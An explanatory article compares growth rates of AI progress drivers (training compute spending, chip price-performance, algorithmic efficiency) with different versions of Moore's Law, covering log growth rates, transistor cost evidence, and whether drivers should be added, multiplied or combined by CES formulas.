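# Extending Moore's Law to several drivers of AI progress, and how the growth rates compare

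## Moore's Law, growth rates and what drives AI progress

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electronic switches that make up processors and memory, and fitting more of them onto a piece of silicon has made computing cheaper for six decades. Moore's Law is an empirical trend in a single quantity, and no physical principle requires it.

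AI progress has several sources, which grow at the same time but at different rates. Forecasters therefore try to combine them into one annual growth rate, and many compare that rate with Moore's Law to show how fast it is. Most of this work is arithmetic on growth rates, which is easy to get wrong.

### Moore's two statements

Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he first described the trend. Putting more components on one circuit makes each component cheaper, until the circuit is so complex that too many copies come out faulty. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, put that number at about 50 and observed that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected the rate to hold for at least ten years,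 which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's account, *1965*, he had drawn a line through five data points.

The forecast held up, and ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its sources to see whether it could last. Annual doubling since the first planar transistor of 1959 implied growth of about 65,000-fold by 1975. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, or about 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. Designers had nearly used up that source, and Moore thought it could contribute another factor of four at most. He concluded that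 growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

"Moore's Law" now usually refers to the 1975 version. Intel's *Press Kit* adds the condition "with minimal rise in cost". There is also an 18-month version, from Moore's colleague David House, which concerns chip performance. Chip makers came to treat the trend as a target, which made the prediction "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to the Computer History Museum.

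In 1975, Moore split a trend into factors that multiply together, estimated each one, asked which would run out, and recombined the rest. AI forecasters now follow the same procedure.

### Where AI progress comes from

An AI model is a program with a very large number of numerical settings. Training uses examples to adjust those settings until the program performs well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three inputs to progress in the most advanced models: compute (the hardware and other computing resources behind a model), better algorithms, and data.

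Forecasters who want a growth rate usually split compute into two drivers, because a developer can get more of it by buying better chips, which do more arithmetic per dollar, or by spending more dollars. For most of the history of AI, nearly all the growth in compute came from better chips. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) shows the compute used to train AI models doubling roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010, about the pace of Moore's Law, and much faster since. In Henshall's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (2023), Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes the change to developers realising around 2010 that bigger models did not run into the diminishing returns most people had expected. They began to pay for much larger training runs, and Moore's Law was no longer a good guide to the growth in total compute.

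The third driver is algorithms that need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives examples including the filtering of training data and the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which current language models use. Data filtering counts as an algorithmic improvement because a model that learns from cleaner data reaches a given level of performance with less compute. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gains in this category, which would make its usual name, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer.

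### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Together with the chip's working life, it determines how many FLOP a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

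A hypothetical laboratory spends $10 million on training a model in its first year. Each dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP. In the second year it spends $20 million, and better chips give it 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so its training compute triples to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its researchers have also found a method that reaches any given test score with half the compute. This doubles algorithmic efficiency and brings effective compute to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

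The laboratory would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train an equally good model with its first-year methods, though it never performed that many. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, defined the idea in much the same way. It compared the computation needed to train 2018's models with the computation needed to enlarge 2012's models until they performed as well, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas.

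Effective compute grew sixfold in the example: 2 (spending) × 1.5 (chips) × 2 (algorithms). Only the last two lower the cost of a given result. Together they cut it to a third, so the laboratory could retrain its $10 million first-year model for about $3.3 million. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect, because it lets poorer developers reach a level that only rich ones could afford before. A developer who spends the same $10 million again gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

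Pilz and colleagues write performance *p* as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Hardware turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. The simple multiplication in the example is a special case, in which a new method saves the same proportion of compute on small and large training runs. Epoch AI warns that this is a simplification, because some methods save a larger proportion on larger runs.

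Effective compute also does not measure how good a model is, and six times the effective compute does not make a model six times as capable. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a hard metric such as test-set error, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world.

### Five ways to state one growth rate

Publications on AI state growth in at least five units, sometimes in two or three of them on the same page. All five carry the same information as long as growth is steady. Write *g* for the growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in one year, and *T* for the doubling time in years. Then:

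- percentage growth per year = (*g* − 1) × 100
- growth factor *g* = 2^(1/*T*), and doubling time *T* = ln 2 ÷ ln *g*
- orders of magnitude (OOM) per year = log₁₀ *g*, where one OOM is a factor of ten
- log growth rate = ln *g*, the natural logarithm of the growth factor, which also equals 0.693 ÷ *T*

Moore's Law describes a doubling every two years, so the yearly growth factor is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. This is growth of 41% a year. Growth of 50% a year would compound to 125% in two years, which is more than a doubling. The base-ten logarithm of 1.41 is 0.15 and the natural logarithm is 0.35.

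A seven-month doubling means 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71 doublings in a year, and 2 to the power 1.71 is 3.28.

| Steady growth | Growth factor | Per cent a year | OOM a year | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 1.41× | 41% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Doubles every year | 2× | 100% | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.28× | 228% | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| Tenfold every year | 10× | 900% | 1.00 | 2.30 |

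A well-known estimate is that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) correctly converts this to growth of over 200% a year and more than a thousandfold in six years. The paper also states that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, but this is an interpretation of the growth in task length.

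Similar growth rates can look different when they are reported in different units. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from 2023, the assumed growth in spending is 146% to 246% a year, while the historical rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision is 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The low end of the spending range is a factor of 2.46 a year, almost the same as the algorithmic rate, which is a factor of 2.51. Reductions are also reported in different forms. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years; Pilz and colleagues report the same result as a 97.7% reduction.

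The log growth rate is the easiest of the five measures to calculate with, because log rates add when growth factors multiply. In the hypothetical laboratory, the log rates are 0.69 for spending, 0.41 for chips and 0.69 for algorithms. They sum to 1.79, the natural logarithm of the combined growth factor of 6. Dividing each rate by the sum gives that driver's share of the growth, which is a little under a quarter for chips.

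Moore's 1975 revision follows from the same sum. The natural logarithms of the factors 20, 32 and 100 are 3.0, 3.5 and 4.6, which add up to about 11.1. Over sixteen years, that is 0.69 a year, or one doubling every year. Without the 4.6 for cleverness, the rate is 0.40 a year, or a doubling about every 21 months, which Moore rounded to two years.

### What "twice as fast as Moore's Law" means

Someone who says that a trend runs twice as fast as Moore's Law might have doubled any of three numbers.

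| What doubles | Growth factor | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Moore's Law itself) | 1.41× | 24 months | 20 years |
| The log growth rate | 2.00× | 12 months | 10 years |
| The percentage | 1.83× | 14 months | 11.4 years |
| The growth factor | 2.83× | 8 months | 6.6 years |

"Twice as fast" ordinarily means achieving the same growth in half the time, and only doubling the log rate gives that result. A worse problem with doubling the percentage is that the result depends on the period used. Moore's Law is 41% growth a year, and doubling that percentage gives a factor of 1.83 a year. Doubling the equivalent monthly rate of 2.9% gives a factor of 1.98 a year, and doubling the equivalent 3,100% a decade gives only 1.51. The log rate scales in proportion to the period, so doubling it by the month, year or decade gives the same result.

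A common mistake in writing on AI is to compare growth rates by dividing the annual growth factors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes an algorithmic gain of 3× per year as about twice the rate of Moore's Law, which it puts at 1.5× per year for computing per dollar. The log rates are 1.10 and 0.41, so the algorithmic trend is about 2.7 times as fast. Comparing totals over a period is also misleading. Hernandez and Brown compare their 44-fold gain with 11-fold for Moore's Law over the same seven years. The ratio of the totals is four, but the ratio of the log rates is about 1.6.

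### The steps of the estimate

With these tools, the estimate goes in six steps, and an early choice can change the answer as much as any later measurement.

1. Choose a baseline. A two-year doubling of transistor counts has a log rate of 0.35. Other versions of Moore's Law have other rates, and every "times as fast" figure divides by this number.
2. Choose a formula. Multiplying the drivers, as the invented laboratory did, assumes that each gain applies in full on top of the others.
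3. Measure each driver over a stated period, convert it to a log rate, and keep its range of error.
4. Combine the rates, counting each driver once. A measured trend in training compute already contains both better chips and higher spending, so adding a separate rate for chips would count them twice.
5. Convert the total into capability, since effective compute is an input and a forecast usually concerns what models can do.
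6. Project the total forward, driver by driver. Moore's Law slowed after 1975 because one of its three factors was running out while the other two carried on.

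## Choosing the version of Moore's Law to compare with

By 1995, people used "Moore's Law" for almost any semiconductor trend that "when plotted on semi-log paper approximates a straight line", as Moore wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). Any quantity that grows exponentially at a constant rate forms a straight line on such paper, whatever the rate.

Writers on AI use four of these trends as baselines: the number of transistors on a chip, the number per unit of area (density), the cost of one transistor, and computing speed per dollar. For decades, smaller transistors improved all four at once, so it hardly mattered which one a writer meant. The trends have since diverged. Computing speed per dollar has recently grown by about 50% a year, while the cost of a transistor has barely fallen since about 2020 and may now be rising.

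### Transistors per chip

In the strict sense, Moore's Law is about the number of transistors per chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, treats this number as doubling steadily every two years from 1971 to 2014. Its figure of 35% a year is the log growth rate. *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, dates the two-year doubling from the 1960s to the 2010s and describes it as slowing.

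A chip can hold more transistors if it is bigger or if the transistors are smaller. AI chips can hardly get any bigger. Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, points out that the largest processors now fill the whole area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That area is roughly 800 square millimetres. Designers can use more silicon only by joining several pieces, called dies, in one package, and the number of transistors per chip then depends on whether the package counts as one chip or several.

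Projections for such packages are rough. An unsigned article on the electronics site ALLPCB estimates that the largest single dies have about 100 billion transistors and projects that multi-die processors will pass a trillion within a decade. Tenfold growth in ten years is 1.26× a year, or a doubling every three years. The projection is a minimum, so growth could be faster, and it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

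### Density

Density improves with each new "node", or generation of manufacturing process. Chip makers label nodes with a length in nanometres that no longer matches any real part of the transistor. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, each new node used to cut linear dimensions by 30%. This cut the area of a transistor by about half (0.7² = 0.49), which doubled density. A new node every two years gives the familiar growth rate of 1.41× a year.

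TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, publishes the density gain of each node over an earlier one. Each yearly rate below is the gain averaged over the time between the two nodes' first years of volume production.

| Step | Years | Gain in logic density | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015 to 2018 | 3× | 1.44× |
| N7 to N5 | 2018 to 2020 | 1.8× | 1.34× |
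| N5 to N3E | 2020 to 2023 | 1.6× | 1.17× |
| N2 to A14 (planned) | 2025 to 2028 | 1.23× | 1.07× |

The first and third gains come from TSMC. The second is calculated from the area figures in *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, and the last comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. At the planned rate, density would take about ten years to double. Even that may be optimistic, since TSMC has already delayed A16, a node on the same roadmap, from 2026 to 2027.

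These figures also cover only logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic. Much of a real chip's area is on-chip memory, whose cells stopped shrinking at the 5nm node, according to Or-Bach. As a result, although TSMC's N2P process fits 1.2 times as much logic into the same area as N3E, it makes a typical mixed chip only 1.15 times as dense.

Density also overstates what an AI model gains from a new node. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a large chip from 12nm to 3nm makes typical AI work at most 2.9 times as fast, whereas three generations of Moore's Law would suggest eight times. It splits running time by bottleneck. A language model spends about 64% of its time on arithmetic, 10% on waiting for delays inside the chip and 26% on moving data to and from memory. A 3nm chip would do the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast. If the delay-bound work speeds up with the square root of the extra density,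 it runs about 2.6 times as fast. Smaller transistors do not speed up the memory traffic. The new running time is 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6 + 0.26, or about 0.34 of the old, which is a speed-up of 2.9 times.

Designers can buy faster memory separately, and usually do, so the 2.9 measures only the contribution of the node.

### Cost per transistor

TechInsights estimates that the cost of a transistor fell 20% to 30% a year when each node doubled density, so a dollar bought 1.25 to 1.43 times as many transistors each year as the year before. Moore described a faster decline. A memory chip with over four million transistors cost less in 1995 than a single transistor had in 1960, and he estimated that the cost per transistor had fallen by a factor of about ten million. Over 35 years, that means transistors per dollar grew 1.58× a year.

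Many writers think this decline ended around 2011. The magazine Asterisk, using data from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling that year, at the 28nm node, and has since risen to about its 2005 level. Or-Bach argued the same in 2014, though his company develops stacked chips, an alternative to shrinking transistors. He now cites Milind Shah of Google, who told a 2023 industry conference that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen".

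The evidence for 2011 is questionable. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced the graphs of rising costs to a single IBS report, according to a summary of his keynote on the blog of Cadence, which makes chip-design software. The report relied on a model because the foundries that manufacture chips keep their costs secret. Later estimates use different models and show costs still falling after 28nm. The table gives transistor costs relative to the cost at 12nm, which is set to 1.

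| Estimate | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defying Moore* | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| CSET | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.72 | n/a |
| *CATCH* costs with *Defying Moore* areas | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The CSET row starts from foundry prices for a hypothetical processor with 90.7 billion transistors, described in eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*. It would cost $331 at 16/12nm, $233 at 7nm and $238 at 5nm. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* also gives the last two prices. The third row multiplies the cost per square millimetre in *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, by the area per transistor at each node.

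CSET's cost curve may be flat from 7nm to 5nm only because of errors in its price estimates. Jones (2020), who sells cost models, argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that CSET's prices were too low at 90nm and too high at 5nm, with the error growing steadily in between. Correcting such an error would make the curve fall further.

So transistor costs probably kept falling after 2011, but much more slowly than before. Chip makers took about six years to get from 12nm to 3nm. At the old pace of 20% to 30% a year, a 3nm transistor would have cost between an eighth and a quarter as much as a 12nm one, but the estimates in the table are half or more.

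The newest nodes may reverse the fall in cost per transistor. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. He attributes the increase to the price of new factories, which has risen from $16 billion to nearly $30 billion for the same monthly output, and to the share of very large chips ruined by manufacturing defects. His model is proprietary and its absolute costs are uncertain. CSET's price of $238 works out to only $2.60 per billion transistors at the same 5nm node. Bajarin puts more weight on the direction of the change than on the absolute costs.

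### How chips kept improving after Dennard scaling

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster. In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out that a transistor's power use falls in proportion to its area, so a chip full of smaller transistors runs no hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, let designers raise the clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, with every generation. It broke down once transistors became small enough to leak current. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Asterisk notes.

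Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at the same time. This approach suits AI well because training repeats the same multiplications and additions over huge tables of numbers, and most of these operations do not depend on each other. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally built to draw images, already worked this way. Chip makers then added circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic AI needs.

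AI chips have also become faster by using shorter numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025. For a fixed number format, the speed of AI chips has doubled every 2.3 years, or grown 1.35× a year, according to Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

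Asterisk reports that the peak rate at which processors can read main memory grew 30-fold in twenty years (about 1.19× a year), while peak arithmetic speed grew 90,000-fold (about 1.77× a year). Quoted arithmetic speeds therefore often exceed what a model can use.

### Computing speed per dollar

Price-performance reflects all these improvements, along with whatever the seller charges. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and finds a doubling every 2.5 years, or 1.32× a year, slightly slower than Moore's Law. The rate was 1.40× for GPUs that researchers used for machine learning and 1.26× for the top-performing GPUs at each date. Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) found a similar rate for data-centre chips, using prices that included a share of the server's cost.

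Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is higher, at 1.49× a year since 2023. It uses sales as well as prices, so each chip counts in proportion to what buyers spend on it. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all AI chips sold by their total price in constant 2025 dollars. Performance is peak operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 100 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores the same as one that does 200 on 8-bit numbers. Switching to shorter numbers therefore doesn't add to the trend.

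A straight-line fit to the logarithm of quarterly price-performance, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. On the log scale, that is about 1.15 times as fast as Moore's Law with a two-year doubling. The interval runs from 0.9 to 1.5 times as fast, so we can't conclude from this fit that price-performance is growing faster than Moore's Law.

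Growth was also uneven. Until mid-2024, most spending went on one Nvidia chip, the H100, and performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. Buyers then moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which offered roughly twice the H100's performance per dollar, and growth rose to roughly a doubling each year. Chips bought in 2025 gave on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. A fit that ended in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress.

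Because the flat stretch comes first, the fitted line is steeper than the overall change. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or only about 1.40× a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, a faster 1.49× a year. A range of 1.4× to 1.5× a year is a fair summary.

The figure has known biases. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads do not reach. It also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay to have them made, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value.

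Computing gets cheaper even though transistors do not, partly because newer designs get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Another reason is that buyers pay far more than the cost of production. Bajarin puts gross margins in the mid-70s per cent, which leaves about a quarter of the price to cover manufacturing. A rise in the cost of a transistor therefore has a limited effect on the price, unless the seller passes it on with the same markup.

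### The components of Moore's Law

In 1975, Moore split the growth in components per chip into three factors, which average 1.21× a year for larger chips, 1.24× for finer lines and 1.33× for cleverer design over sixteen years.

Moore expected the gains from cleverness to run out, but he delayed the slowdown in his forecast by about five years. He explained in 1995 that Intel had denser memory chips of a new type nearly ready, and he had thought they would keep the old trend going. They never reached the market as memories, because stray radiation from the packaging corrupted their data. Growth slowed at once, so the inside information had made his forecast worse. For the next twenty years, chip size and line width stayed close to their old trends, and the number of components per chip followed their product, as his decomposition implied. That product doubled about every 21 months, and Moore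 concluded that he should have drawn that line in 1975.

By 1995 Moore was more worried about money. A production tool that had cost about $12,000 in 1968 was heading for $12 million, and he thought finance would eventually determine the pace of progress.

Bloom and colleagues measured the rise in research effort. They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year.

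The increase is between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how broadly spending is defined. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one company. The productivity estimates are also based on a constant growth rate for transistor counts. If that growth has slowed, research productivity has fallen by even more.

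Chip makers sustained Moore's Law by spending more every decade, just as AI developers now sustain progress with growing budgets. Rising spending therefore doesn't make AI progress more artificial than Moore's Law.

### Which version to use

The choice of baseline matters most when the trend being compared is fixed. The last column shows the log growth rate of a 3× a year trend, such as the algorithmic gain in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, divided by the log growth rate of each baseline.

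| Version of Moore's Law | Long-run growth factor | Recent growth factor | How many times as fast a 3× trend is (long-run / recent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.41× | 1.26× or more (projected) | 3.2 / up to 4.8 |
| Logic density | 1.41× | 1.17×, then 1.07× (planned) | 3.2 / 7 to 16 |
| Transistors per dollar | 1.25× to 1.43× | about 1× or below | 3.1 to 4.9 / no meaningful ratio |
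| Computing speed per dollar | 1.32× | 1.49× | 4.0 / 2.8 |

The same AI trend can be three or sixteen times as fast as "Moore's Law", depending on which version is the baseline, and the larger ratio reflects the baseline's slowdown more than AI progress. Cost per transistor is the worst baseline because its trend is near zero, so the ratio can take almost any value.

A claim about technology, such as how quickly engineers can fit more transistors on a chip, should use density. Most readers will have the historical 1.41× in mind, so that is the rate to quote, with the recent slowdown stated separately. A claim about cost should use price-performance, because buyers of computing pay for arithmetic, not transistors. *From AGI to ASI* uses a price-performance baseline, which suits the algorithmic comparison because better algorithms, like better chips, lower the cost of a given result.

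## Deciding whether to add the drivers or multiply them

Genewein and colleagues use rates at which chips improve 1.5× a year, spending grows 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. Multiplying the three drivers gives growth of 11.25× a year. Adding them, starting from equal levels, gives 2.33× in the first year. If the slowest driver is a bottleneck, growth ends up near 1.5× a year. The choice of formula can matter more than errors in measuring the rates.

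In the formulas below, the drivers are *X*₁ (chips), *X*₂ (spending) and *X*₃ (algorithms), and *Y* is the total. Each driver starts at 1 and has a growth factor *g* and a log growth rate *r*. The log rate is 0.41 for chips, 0.92 for spending and 1.10 for algorithms.

### The four formulas

The simplest formula is a sum, *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃. It assumes that each driver adds its own amount of capability and would go on adding it if the other two vanished. A year later each driver is *g* times as large, so the new total is *g*₁*X*₁ + *g*₂*X*₂ + *g*₃*X*₃. Dividing by the old total gives

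growth factor of the sum = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + *s*₃*g*₃,

where *s* is each driver's share of the old total. With equal shares, that is (1.5 + 2.5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2.33. The total is now 7, of which algorithms make up 43%, so growth in the second year is 2.50×. By the tenth year algorithms make up 84% of the total and growth is 2.92×. It approaches 3× but never reaches it. A sum of exponentials with different rates is therefore not an exponential itself, and it has no single growth rate to quote.

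If the drivers multiply, *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂ × *X*₃, and each one scales the effect of the others. Taking logarithms gives ln *Y* = ln *X*₁ + ln *X*₂ + ln *X*₃, so the log growth rate of the total is *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ = 2.42. The total grows by a factor of e^2.42, or about 11.25, every year, whatever the starting levels.

This is usually what people mean by a "sum of drivers". *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls the method "counting the OOMs" and adds about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from compute to about 0.5 from algorithms. Adding these to get one order of magnitude is the same as multiplying two growth factors of about 3.16× to get 10×.

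A weighted product gives each driver an exponent, *Y* = *X*₁^ε₁ × *X*₂^ε₂ × *X*₃^ε₃. The exponent is the driver's elasticity, the percentage change in the total that follows a one per cent change in that driver. Taking logarithms again gives a log growth rate of ε₁*r*₁ + ε₂*r*₂ + ε₃*r*₃. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, models research capacity with one such driver, compute. In the model, compute quadruples every year and has an elasticity of one half, so research capacity only doubles every year.

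The table applies different weights to the three example rates.

| Weights on chips, spending, algorithms | Log growth rate | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.42 | 11.25× |
| ½, ½, 1 | 1.76 | 5.81× |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1.21 | 3.35× |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.81 | 2.24× |

Halving every weight halves the log rate, but it cuts the growth factor from 11.25 to 3.35. Economists call the weighted product a Cobb-Douglas function and usually require the weights to sum to one, so that doubling every input doubles the output. The output then grows at a weighted average of the drivers' log rates, so it can't grow faster than the fastest driver. With a weight of one on each driver, doubling all three multiplies the output by eight.

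The fourth formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace another: if the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, a buyer who minimises costs changes the ratio in which they use them by σ%. With ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ and weights *a* that sum to one, the formula is

*Y*^ρ = *a*₁*X*₁^ρ + *a*₂*X*₂^ρ + *a*₃*X*₃^ρ.

To get the growth rate, differentiate both sides with respect to time. The left side gives ρ*Y*^ρ times the log growth rate of *Y*, and each term on the right gives ρ*aX*^ρ times that driver's *r*. Dividing through by ρ*Y*^ρ leaves

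log growth rate of *Y* = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + *s*₃*r*₃, where *s* = *aX*^ρ ÷ *Y*^ρ.

The result is again an average weighted by shares, but σ determines how the shares change. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the fastest driver's share grows until it dominates. As σ approaches infinity, the formula becomes a weighted sum. At σ = 1 the shares stay constant, which gives the weighted product with weights summing to one. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a driver that grows faster than the others loses share, and the slowest driver eventually determines the overall growth rate. At σ = 0 the output is proportional to the scarcest input.

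| Formula | First year | Second year | Tenth year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.33× | 2.50× | 2.92× | 3× |
| Product | 11.25× | 11.25× | 11.25× | 11.25× |
| Weighted product, weights of ⅓ | 2.24× | 2.24× | 2.24× | 2.24× |
| CES with σ = 0.5, equal weights | 2.14× | 1.96× | 1.51× | 1.5× |

Only the plain product grows faster than its fastest driver.

### Why effective compute is a product

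The units mostly determine whether to add or multiply. Spending is in dollars and price-performance is in FLOP per dollar, so multiplying them gives FLOP. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, measures software efficiency in effective FLOP per FLOP, so multiplying by that gives effective FLOP. Adding dollars to FLOP per dollar gives a meaningless total, and its growth rate depends on the units chosen. If the chip driver in the example were measured in a unit a thousandth the size, it would start at 1,000 instead of 1, and the sum would grow 1.50× in its first year instead of 2.33×, while the product would still grow 11.25×.

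Moore's 1975 calculation had the same structure. The number of components on a chip equals its area times the number of components per unit of area, so Moore could multiply his factors without a theory of how they interact.

The formal model of Pilz and colleagues, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), shows what else the multiplication needs. It requires only that both functions improve over time. Two further assumptions turn it into a product:

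- Every dollar buys the same number of operations, *H*, so the compute budget is *b* = *H* × *i*.
- Better algorithms make every operation worth *S* old ones, so *f*ₐ(*b*) = *F*(*S* × *b*), where *F* is the fixed curve that related compute to performance in the base year.

Substituting the first into the second gives *p* = *F*(*S* × *H* × *i*). The three drivers affect performance only through their product, effective compute. The log growth rate of effective compute is the sum of theirs.

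Hernandez and Brown multiplied growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency, by their measure, 25-fold, for a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. They called the estimate speculative and the two trends "somehow multiplicative". Adding the factors would give 300,025, which wrongly implies that a 25-fold reduction in the compute needed made almost no difference.

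Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the same product to forecast AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. In each simulated future, it multiplies algorithmic gains, investment and FLOP per dollar, and such AI becomes achievable in the first year the result exceeds a randomly drawn requirement. Multiplying the drivers doesn't require assuming constant growth, because each can slow at a different time. In this model, algorithmic gains, spending and gains from specialised chips each have their own ceiling.

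The cost of a fixed result leaves out spending, so in the example it falls 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to at least 4×. It is also easy to leave out a driver by accident. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) multiplies computing speed per dollar by yearly investment in computing, then by the fraction of computing that goes to AI research, which it holds constant. A constant factor has a log growth rate of zero, so if AI's share of computing were doubling every year, the calculation would miss a factor of two a year.

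### Where the plain product goes wrong

The price of compute can rise when the world expands its stock quickly. GATE uses Nvidia's H100 as its benchmark, which costs about $30,000 for 10¹⁵ operations a second, so small buyers get roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. For the world as a whole, GATE assumes that the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with its speed, because chip factories and their suppliers take years to grow. The extra cost depends on purchases relative to the existing stock. If spending grows steadily, compute grows at the same rate, though at a higher price. If spending jumps suddenly, compute rises much less than proportionally.

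The stock of installed chips is this year's purchases plus the chips that survive from earlier years. Better chips improve only the new purchases, while better software improves every chip already running. A fleet of 100 units that loses 30 a year, GATE's depreciation rate, and gains 50 from new purchases grows to 120. If the new chips are twice as good, it grows to the equivalent of 170. If software efficiency doubles instead, the 120 units do the work of 240. Under steady growth, the fleet eventually grows in proportion to the product of the drivers, but a forecaster who multiplies the world's computing capacity by this year's chip improvement will overestimate it. This problem doesn't arise when estimating the cost of a single training run on the latest chips.

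A more serious difficulty, which Epoch AI warns about, is that the second assumption above fails if better algorithms save a larger proportion of compute on larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures this for the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, and the paper estimates its advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Other changes, such as switching between two common methods of adjusting a model's settings, seemed to save the same proportion at every scale.

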